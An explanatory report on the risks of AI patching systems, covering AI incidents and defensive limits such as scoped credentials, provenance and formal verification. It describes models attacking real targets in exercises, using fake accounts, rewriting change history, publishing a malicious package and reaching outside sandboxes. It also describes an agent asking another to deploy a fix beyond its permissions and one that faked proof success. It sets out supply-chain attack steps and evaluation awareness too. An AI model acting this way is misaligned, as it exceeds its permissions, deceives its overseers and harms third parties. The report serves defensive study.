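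In the summer of 2026, models acted against real people during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs after noticing data leaving one of its systems on 28 July. In 10 of them, a model had acted against real people or organisations without permission. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Claude Mythos 5 and 2 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%.

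In the most serious run, Mythos 5 used Tan's method. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours and that the model rewrote the history of its changes when someone challenged it. The maintainer did not accept the pull request, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The model had no special permission in the project and could only propose a change, as any GitHub user can.

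Anthropic found four more incidents in its own records. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a hacking test. The company that built the tests had mistakenly connected them to the internet, although the instructions told the model it was in a simulation without internet access. *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack* (Gooding, 2026) reports that in one case Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages, and compromised a security vendor. The package was called `mlflow-ui` (Hakan, 2026, *Edition 14*) and could pass for part of MLflow, a widely used program for managing machine-learning projects. The model did not need release permission in anyone's project, because anyone can publish a new package on PyPI.

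Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the company's weak operational security and two faults in the model: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. This is the milder kind of divergence, because the models were trying to win an exercise that people had set for them, and nothing suggests that they wanted to keep access for their own purposes. A patching system with the same faults could still do serious damage, for instance by turning off a check that kept it from finishing a patch.

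For AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise with simulated people to test the defence that Mythos 5 had thought the people in the original were part of the simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers gave similar results, though Mythos 5 was the worst.

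Much of a patching system's real work looks like an exercise. The system receives a copy of a project, a known flaw and a sandbox, as it would in a benchmark or training task. A model that takes fewer precautions in exercises might also take fewer on a real project that it mistakes for one.

### Reasons to think the risk is small now

All four incidents happened in tests that asked a model to attack something, with the usual filters off. A patching system gets a different task, and its operator has no reason to turn the filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

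Misbehaviour is rare in normal use. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, and no case of overtly malicious action or long-term strategic deception. If a company's patching system writes 200 patches a day and needs 50 responses for each, it produces 10,000 responses a day, so a rate of 0.01% would still mean one workaround a day. But these would be shortcuts towards completing the task, and an operator can see them in the logs and correct them.

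Newer models also do much better in tests of temptation. In O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, Anthropic researchers describe giving models routine tasks in sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses, where something outside the sandbox would help them finish. Pogorelec's article gives the results for the use of outside credentials or files:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
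|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The model AISI found most aggressive also did far worse than its successors in this test, which is some evidence that such tests measure something real.

O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that recent Claude models still reached out of the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, so the 3.1% seems to include only cases that Anthropic considers misuse of what the models found outside. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced reaching outside by up to 96%. This is also a clue to motive, because a system determined to gain access would have little reason to stop when told the rules, while one merely eager to finish its task might well stop.

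Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. It raised the rating from "very low" in August 2026 because the incidents had made the company less certain, and kept it at low in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and again for Mythos 5.2 in November. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who often criticises the company, tentatively agrees about Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The rating covers only catastrophes, and an operator would also ask about smaller harms. A back door in one company's product could ruin that company and still be consistent with a low rating.

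### Why tests may not reveal it

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic believes this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic also examines the model's internal activity for unvoiced suspicion, and measures the share of audit transcripts in which the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives this share as 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

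How much this matters depends on which situations make the model suspect a test. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in 1,000 audit transcripts. If all of them count as evidence, its true rate of misbehaviour in similar situations is probably below 0.3%. If 43% are uninformative because the model was on its best behaviour, the remaining 570 still put the rate below about 0.5%, which is a modest loss of precision. The loss is serious if the situations that look like tests are also those with the most at stake, such as an unguarded release key. The model would then be on its best behaviour in the most important audits, and an operator would know little about what it would do with a real key.

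Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the rebuilt exercise, but they disagree about whether the reason was better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If awareness explains much of the improvement, the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox tests may also overstate how much the models improved. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This guards against excusing bad results, but it doesn't help evaluators interpret good ones.

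The limitations listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include the possibilities that models suspect tests more often than the company believes, that dangerous tendencies appear suddenly as models grow, and that some misbehaviour occurs only in particular circumstances and is harder to find than expected. *Sleeper Agents* describes an extreme case of the last possibility, in which the date in the prompt determined whether the model misbehaved.

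The search of 481 million transcripts is also limited for patching because it began by looking for public internet addresses. That is a sensible way to find a model that has broken into someone else's system. But a model that left a flaw half repaired, or weakened a check in the next function, would not have needed the internet, and its transcript would look like ordinary work.

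## Limits that do not depend on trusting the system

Tests cannot yet rule out that a patching system has its own goals or that an outsider has manipulated it. Some limits hold in either case because they depend on what the system can access. For example, a system without a release key cannot publish a release.

An operator would install these limits in roughly the order below. Giving the system a separate identity comes first because the operator cannot narrow or withdraw the system's access while the system uses an engineer's account.

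| Limit | Permission it constrains | What it prevents while it holds |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for one job | All six | The system using an engineer's wider rights |
| Short-lived credentials | Mainly release and deploy | Anyone using a stolen or forgotten key later |
| Files the system cannot edit | Propose and merge | Weakening the tests, the build rules or the system's own permissions |
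| Approval by a different party | Merge | One party changing the main code alone |
| Signed provenance and reproducible builds | Release | Publishing a program that differs from the source code |
| Rehearsed reversal | Deploy | A bad patch staying on machines for days |
| Withdrawal of access | Any of them | The system carrying on after the operator loses confidence in it |

### An agent with no right to deploy

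Anthropic gives each agent an account for a single job. When an alarm goes off in the company's production systems, one agent investigates the cause, writes a report and sometimes writes a code change to fix the bug. According to Clinton, this agent can only write new documents, post in company channels and read production logs, so it cannot deploy anything.

After a model upgrade, this agent used Slack on its own initiative to ask another Claude instance, which could write code, to push the fix. Someone caught the request at a human review gate.

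The permission that mattered let the incident-response agent post in company channels. Some agents with more access read those channels, so its authority included whatever they would do at its request. Miller and Shapiro's worst-case analysis would have revealed this path before the upgrade, when the older model had the same authority and apparently did not use it. A record of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a limit works.

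Clinton concludes that operators should limit access and actions rather than rely on a model's instructions or beliefs about its abilities. An operator who lists a patching system's permissions should also list every agent it can message and what each of those agents can do. Anthropic lets its agents talk to one another on Slack, but it logs every message and treats agents as a new kind of insider threat. Logging helps people notice such a request, but the requirement for human approval stopped the deployment. If the second agent had been able to merge with another AI's approval, the fix might have reached production.

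### Credentials, protected files and approval

A credential that expires within minutes gives a thief little time to use it, and nobody has to remember to delete it. Cline switched to this method after losing its npm token, but it offers no protection against code running inside the release job. In May 2026 an attacker used that weakness against TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. SLSA (2026), the project behind a framework for protecting software on its way from source code to user, describes the steps:

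1. The attacker opened a pull request from a fork, and one of TanStack's workflows ran its code with the project's own rights.
2. The code planted tampered files in a cache that the release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow ran, the tampered files read its short-lived token from the machine's memory and published straight to npm.

The attacker published 84 malicious package files this way, and the malware spread to more than 170 packages. Publishing took 6 minutes 35 seconds, according to Security Boulevard (2026), so a shorter-lived token would hardly have helped. The release workflow had failed its tests and skipped its publishing step, but the packages were already public. An alert for any package published by a failed run would have exposed the attack within minutes.

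The platform should prevent the system from editing the tests, the build rules or the settings that define its permissions, because an instruction to leave them alone is easy to get around. Even protected checks can fail if the system can switch them off from inside the code it is allowed to write. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote security software along with mathematical proofs that the code was safe. When one agent could not prove some of its code, it added a command telling the proof tool to assume the missing facts, then reported success. Philipp banned the command. The agent later used a setting to exclude whole sections of code from proof. An automatic ban on that setting would have been wrong, because some parts of the program legitimately need it.

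*Vero* (2026), a benchmark of verified software, describes a subtler version of this problem. One submission used a feature of the Lean language that lets the compiler run different code from the code the proofs describe. The proofs were trivially true and established nothing about the running program. That program happened to be correct and matched the reference on all 20,440 generated test cases, so comparing outputs would not have revealed the trick. The benchmark's grader, which agents cannot edit, now rejects submissions that use the feature.

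Requiring someone else's approval limits what a patching system can merge. SLSA's *Source* sets four levels for controlling source code. At the highest, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch, and an AI does not count as a person. A project may permanently exempt a "trusted robot" such as Dependabot from this rule if nobody can single-handedly influence the robot's identity or code. That works for Dependabot because its code determines what it does. A patching system could meet the same definition, but its patches also depend on the bug reports it reads, so a stranger could still influence what it merges.

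Approval fails when reviewers miss a fault or approve without reading. An attacker can also write the pull request's description to mislead an AI reviewer. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) cites a benchmark in which such descriptions led review agents to approve changes that undid earlier security fixes.

### Checking where a release came from

A *provenance* record lists the source code, build platform and settings that produced a package. SLSA's *Build* grades these records by how hard they are to forge:

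| Level | Requirement | Tampering it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists | None, though it catches honest mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Changes made after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Changes made during the build |

The malicious TanStack packages carried validly signed provenance that named the right repository and workflow, because the attacker's code had run inside the real workflow. npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. A level 3 platform would have blocked the route through the cache, but it would still build whatever source code it received, so if a patching system merged a back door, the resulting package would have valid provenance.

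A build is *reproducible* if the same source code and tools always produce an identical file. Someone else can then rebuild a package on separate machines and compare the results. This would have exposed the XZ attack, which relied on a build script that was missing from the repository. A rebuild would also have differed from SolarWinds' tainted version. But two builders who use the same altered compiler, as in Thompson's attack, will produce the same bad file, so the second builder needs tools from a separate source.

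### Undoing changes and withdrawing access

Before letting the system deploy patches, the operator should practise, without the system's help, removing a patch, restoring the data and restarting the service. The system may be wrong about whether these steps will work, as the Replit agent was when it reported that a rollback would not. A patch is much harder to reverse after release. SLSA warns that it is almost impossible to estimate how removing a published revision will affect the software that depends on it, and copies may survive in backups and on developers' machines.

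Withdrawing access can fail because someone overlooks a credential, as Cline did, or because the attacker has prepared for it. On machines infected in the TanStack attack, revoking the stolen token triggered the deletion of the victim's files. An operator who suspects a compromise should therefore disconnect the machine before revoking the credentials. A hostile patching system with deploy permission could set a similar trap. Withdrawing a patching system's access during an ordinary week would show what depends on it, but might not trigger a trap designed for a real emergency.

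### Patches that a machine can check

None of these limits establishes whether a patch is good. For some kinds of patch, software can partly check this in a way that does not depend on trusting whoever wrote the patch.

A program can confirm that a version update changes only the version number and checksum, that the checksum matches the published file, and that the package's provenance names the expected repository. The malicious TanStack packages would have passed all these checks. Waiting a few days before adopting a new version gives others time to notice such an attack but delays urgent fixes.

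An operator can also accept only certain types of edit, such as adding a check before a memory access, and have software reject everything else. This would stop a patch from adding a new function or opening a network connection. The patch could still be wrong, since the incorrect one-line libpng fix was roughly this type of edit. Restricting the system's tools is a weaker measure. The agent in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) can read code, replace text and ask a separate program to check the result, all on a fresh copy of the project. It cannot damage the original, but it can still write any code into the patch.

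Moving code from C to a memory-safe language such as Rust removes a whole class of flaws. In ordinary Rust, the faulty libpng copy would have stopped the program instead of leaking neighbouring memory. But the translation is a very large patch, and someone has to check that it preserves behaviour. Some Rust code, including the standard library, also contains sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler relaxes its guarantees. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that hand-written statements of what each function requires and guarantees covered only a small fraction of the library when progress levelled off around October 2025. An Amazon tool that generates the checks automatically then raised coverage about tenfold.

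A tool can sometimes prove that two versions of a program behave identically. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that Aristotle, an AI agent from the company Harmonic, fixed bugs in a C library for large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. A security fix cannot be equivalent to the original code, but a proof can establish which inputs it affects. For libpng, such a proof would show that the correct fix changes the result only for images whose stride differs from their width. The wrong patch also affects only those images, so the proof would show where damage could occur but not which patch is correct.

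### What a proof guarantees

To tell them apart, someone has to write a *specification*, a statement of what the code should do. A proof checker, such as Lean or Rocq, then verifies every step of a proof that the code meets the specification for all the inputs the specification covers. Nobody has to trust the author of the proof, so an AI can write it.

Here is a specification for the simplified libpng loop:

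```
For every height, every width > 0 and every stride ≥ width:
    the loop reads only inside row and writes only inside the image.
```

The correct fix satisfies this, but so does the wrong patch, which shortened the stride to the width. It places the rows too close together, but they all stay inside the image. The specification also leaves out negative strides, so the crash for images stored from the bottom up remains. A better one, in which `out` is the place where the first row belongs, would be:

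```
For every height, every width > 0 and every stride
where stride ≥ width or stride ≤ −width:
    1. the loop reads only inside row and writes only inside the image;
    2. for every y < height and x < width,
       out[y × stride + x] = byte x of row y.
```

When 100-byte rows are padded to 112 bytes, the second line requires the second row to start at byte 112. The wrong patch starts it at byte 100, so no valid proof exists for that patch. The correct fix satisfies both lines for every image size, including sizes that no test or fuzzer has tried. But the specification covers only this loop. A patch that repaired the loop and added a dangerous function elsewhere in libpng would still pass.

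A specification can also accept any program because its conditions can never be met. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) repeats an example from a benchmark in which an AI had to translate into Lean the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The AI declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition never holds and the translated statement can be proved. In the same way, a specification for the libpng loop that mistakenly assumed the stride was both larger and smaller than the width would accept any patch.

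Philipp found this kind of problem in finished software. The proof tool verified all 49,280 statements about the code, which included an implementation of SSH, the protocol for remote logins. SSH derives its encryption keys by combining several values in a fixed order, and the agent had swapped two of them. When Philipp tested the program against OpenSSH, the connection appeared to start normally, but the first encrypted packet could not be decrypted. Nobody had specified the order, so the proofs did not cover it.

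### Proofs of real software in 2026

Until recently, proofs of this kind took too much labor for most software. The seL4 operating-system kernel, about 8,700 lines of C, took roughly 20 person-years to verify. Philipp estimates that a junior developer needed about six weeks to write and verify one encryption routine, while an agent doing the same work needed about six hours of supervision. This is a single comparison.

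The largest project so far covers compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, as Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports. Anthropic carried it out with Theorem, a verification company. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the system, called OSS-Verify, works:

1. It takes a library and one of its existing fuzzing programs and compiles them into one program that crashes on any invalid memory access.
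2. It automatically generates a specification that this program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 MB.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, typically about 600,000 lines long, and Rocq checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the specification for the patched version.

OSS-Verify, a patching system whose patches come with proofs, covered 239 programs and uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. Its weakness is that code can avoid crashing by doing less, like the "Superman defenses" in DARPA's contest. So the developers penalise patches, give Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and log and audit every patch. A stricter specification would also help. For example, Claude proved in the same project that a zlib implementation in the Linux kernel follows the published standard, according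 to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

Lim and colleagues object that a fuzzing program uses a library in only one way. In their example, a function reads a file in chunks but limits each chunk to the size of the whole file instead of the part that remains. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte file, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end. The fuzzing program reads only once, so the proof succeeds despite the flaw. For 29 libraries, they wrote replacement programs that try every permitted sequence of calls. These are harder to prove, so they published them as open challenges. OSS-Verify's proofs are also limited to versions compiled for RISC-V processors, and most people run copies compiled differently.

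*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a specification helps on ordinary programming work. The researchers wrote formal specifications for 500 real issues in Python projects and tested Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some input. The model resolved 95.1% of the issues when it was given a correct specification, compared with 85.0% without one. When it had to write its own, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed the researchers' audit. Most of the rejected ones constrained only part of the required behaviour, like the first libpng specification.

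### Can checking replace trust?

If software can check patches this thoroughly, an operator might not need to trust the system that writes them. The argument runs:

1. A patch is an object that anyone can inspect.
2. Checking a patch is cheaper than writing one.
3. The checks cover the harms that a patch could do.
4. An operator can therefore safely use patches from a system it does not trust.

People who build verification tools are the most optimistic. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from Galois, which sells formal verification, suggests that security may come to depend on proofs instead of a race to patch. *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), an interview with Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, refers in its subtitle to "the End of 'Trust Me' Code".

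Inspecting the patch is not enough if the system can do other things. Anthropic's incident-response agent acted by sending a message, and the XZ attacker altered the released package. Making the patch the system's only output, as in DARPA's contest, and having someone else build the release solves most of this problem. But the system can still withhold a flaw it has found, which leaves nothing to inspect, or spread an attack across several patches that are each harmless alone.

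Whether checking is easier than writing depends on what is checked. For complex flaws, an expert may need as much understanding to judge a patch as to write it. Proofs seem to avoid this problem, because the proof assistant Rocq checks 600,000 lines that nobody has to read. Machine checking also answers an objection from the late 1970s that *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) revisits. The objection was that mathematicians trust proofs because colleagues read and reuse them, and nobody would do that for long, dull proofs about programs.

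But somebody still has to write and check the specification. Lim and colleagues think this is now the bottleneck, as do Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, and Ma and colleagues' results support them. The effort is easier to justify for code that changes often, because one specification can check many patches. At the earlier estimate of 1.9 hours of reading per correct patch, a specification that took 20 hours to write and review would save time after 11 patches to the same code, if it replaced the reading entirely. Few functions receive that many security fixes, but the same specification would also check ordinary changes, such as the November rework that introduced the libpng flaw.

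*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* describes a cheaper option, in which weaker AI reviewers audit stronger coding agents by running independent checks. The reviewers abstain when no such check exists. The study looked at accidental omissions, so it is unclear how well this would work against deliberate faults.

The claim that checks cover the harms is the weakest part of the argument. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that nobody can generally certify that written requirements match what people need, or that a model of the environment matches the real one, when both keep changing. It recommends treating software written by agents as possibly compromised, limiting what it can affect and collecting evidence after deployment. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib and finding a memory error in the Lean runtime,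 the supporting code that the program runs on, which the proof did not cover. Philipp mentions timing as another gap, since an encryption routine can give correct answers while the time it takes reveals the key.

Supporters of formal verification can reply that patches written by people have the same gaps, and that each proved property rules out a class of faults. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is similarly optimistic but notes that people mean many different things by "formally verified". *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) calls for developers to document exactly what they have proved and what they assume. Philipp relied on several layers of checks, and tests against standard examples and other programs caught faults that the proofs missed.

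That reply works better for accidental faults than for deliberate ones, because a system with its own goals would look for gaps between the checks. The agent that told the proof tool to assume missing facts found a gap even though it was probably only trying to finish its job. A patching system that writes the specification for its own patches also decides what the checker will ignore, so a person or an independent system has to write the specification, and a person has to review it. The operator then does not need to trust the patching system about anything the specification covers, but still needs reviewers and restricted permissions for everything else.
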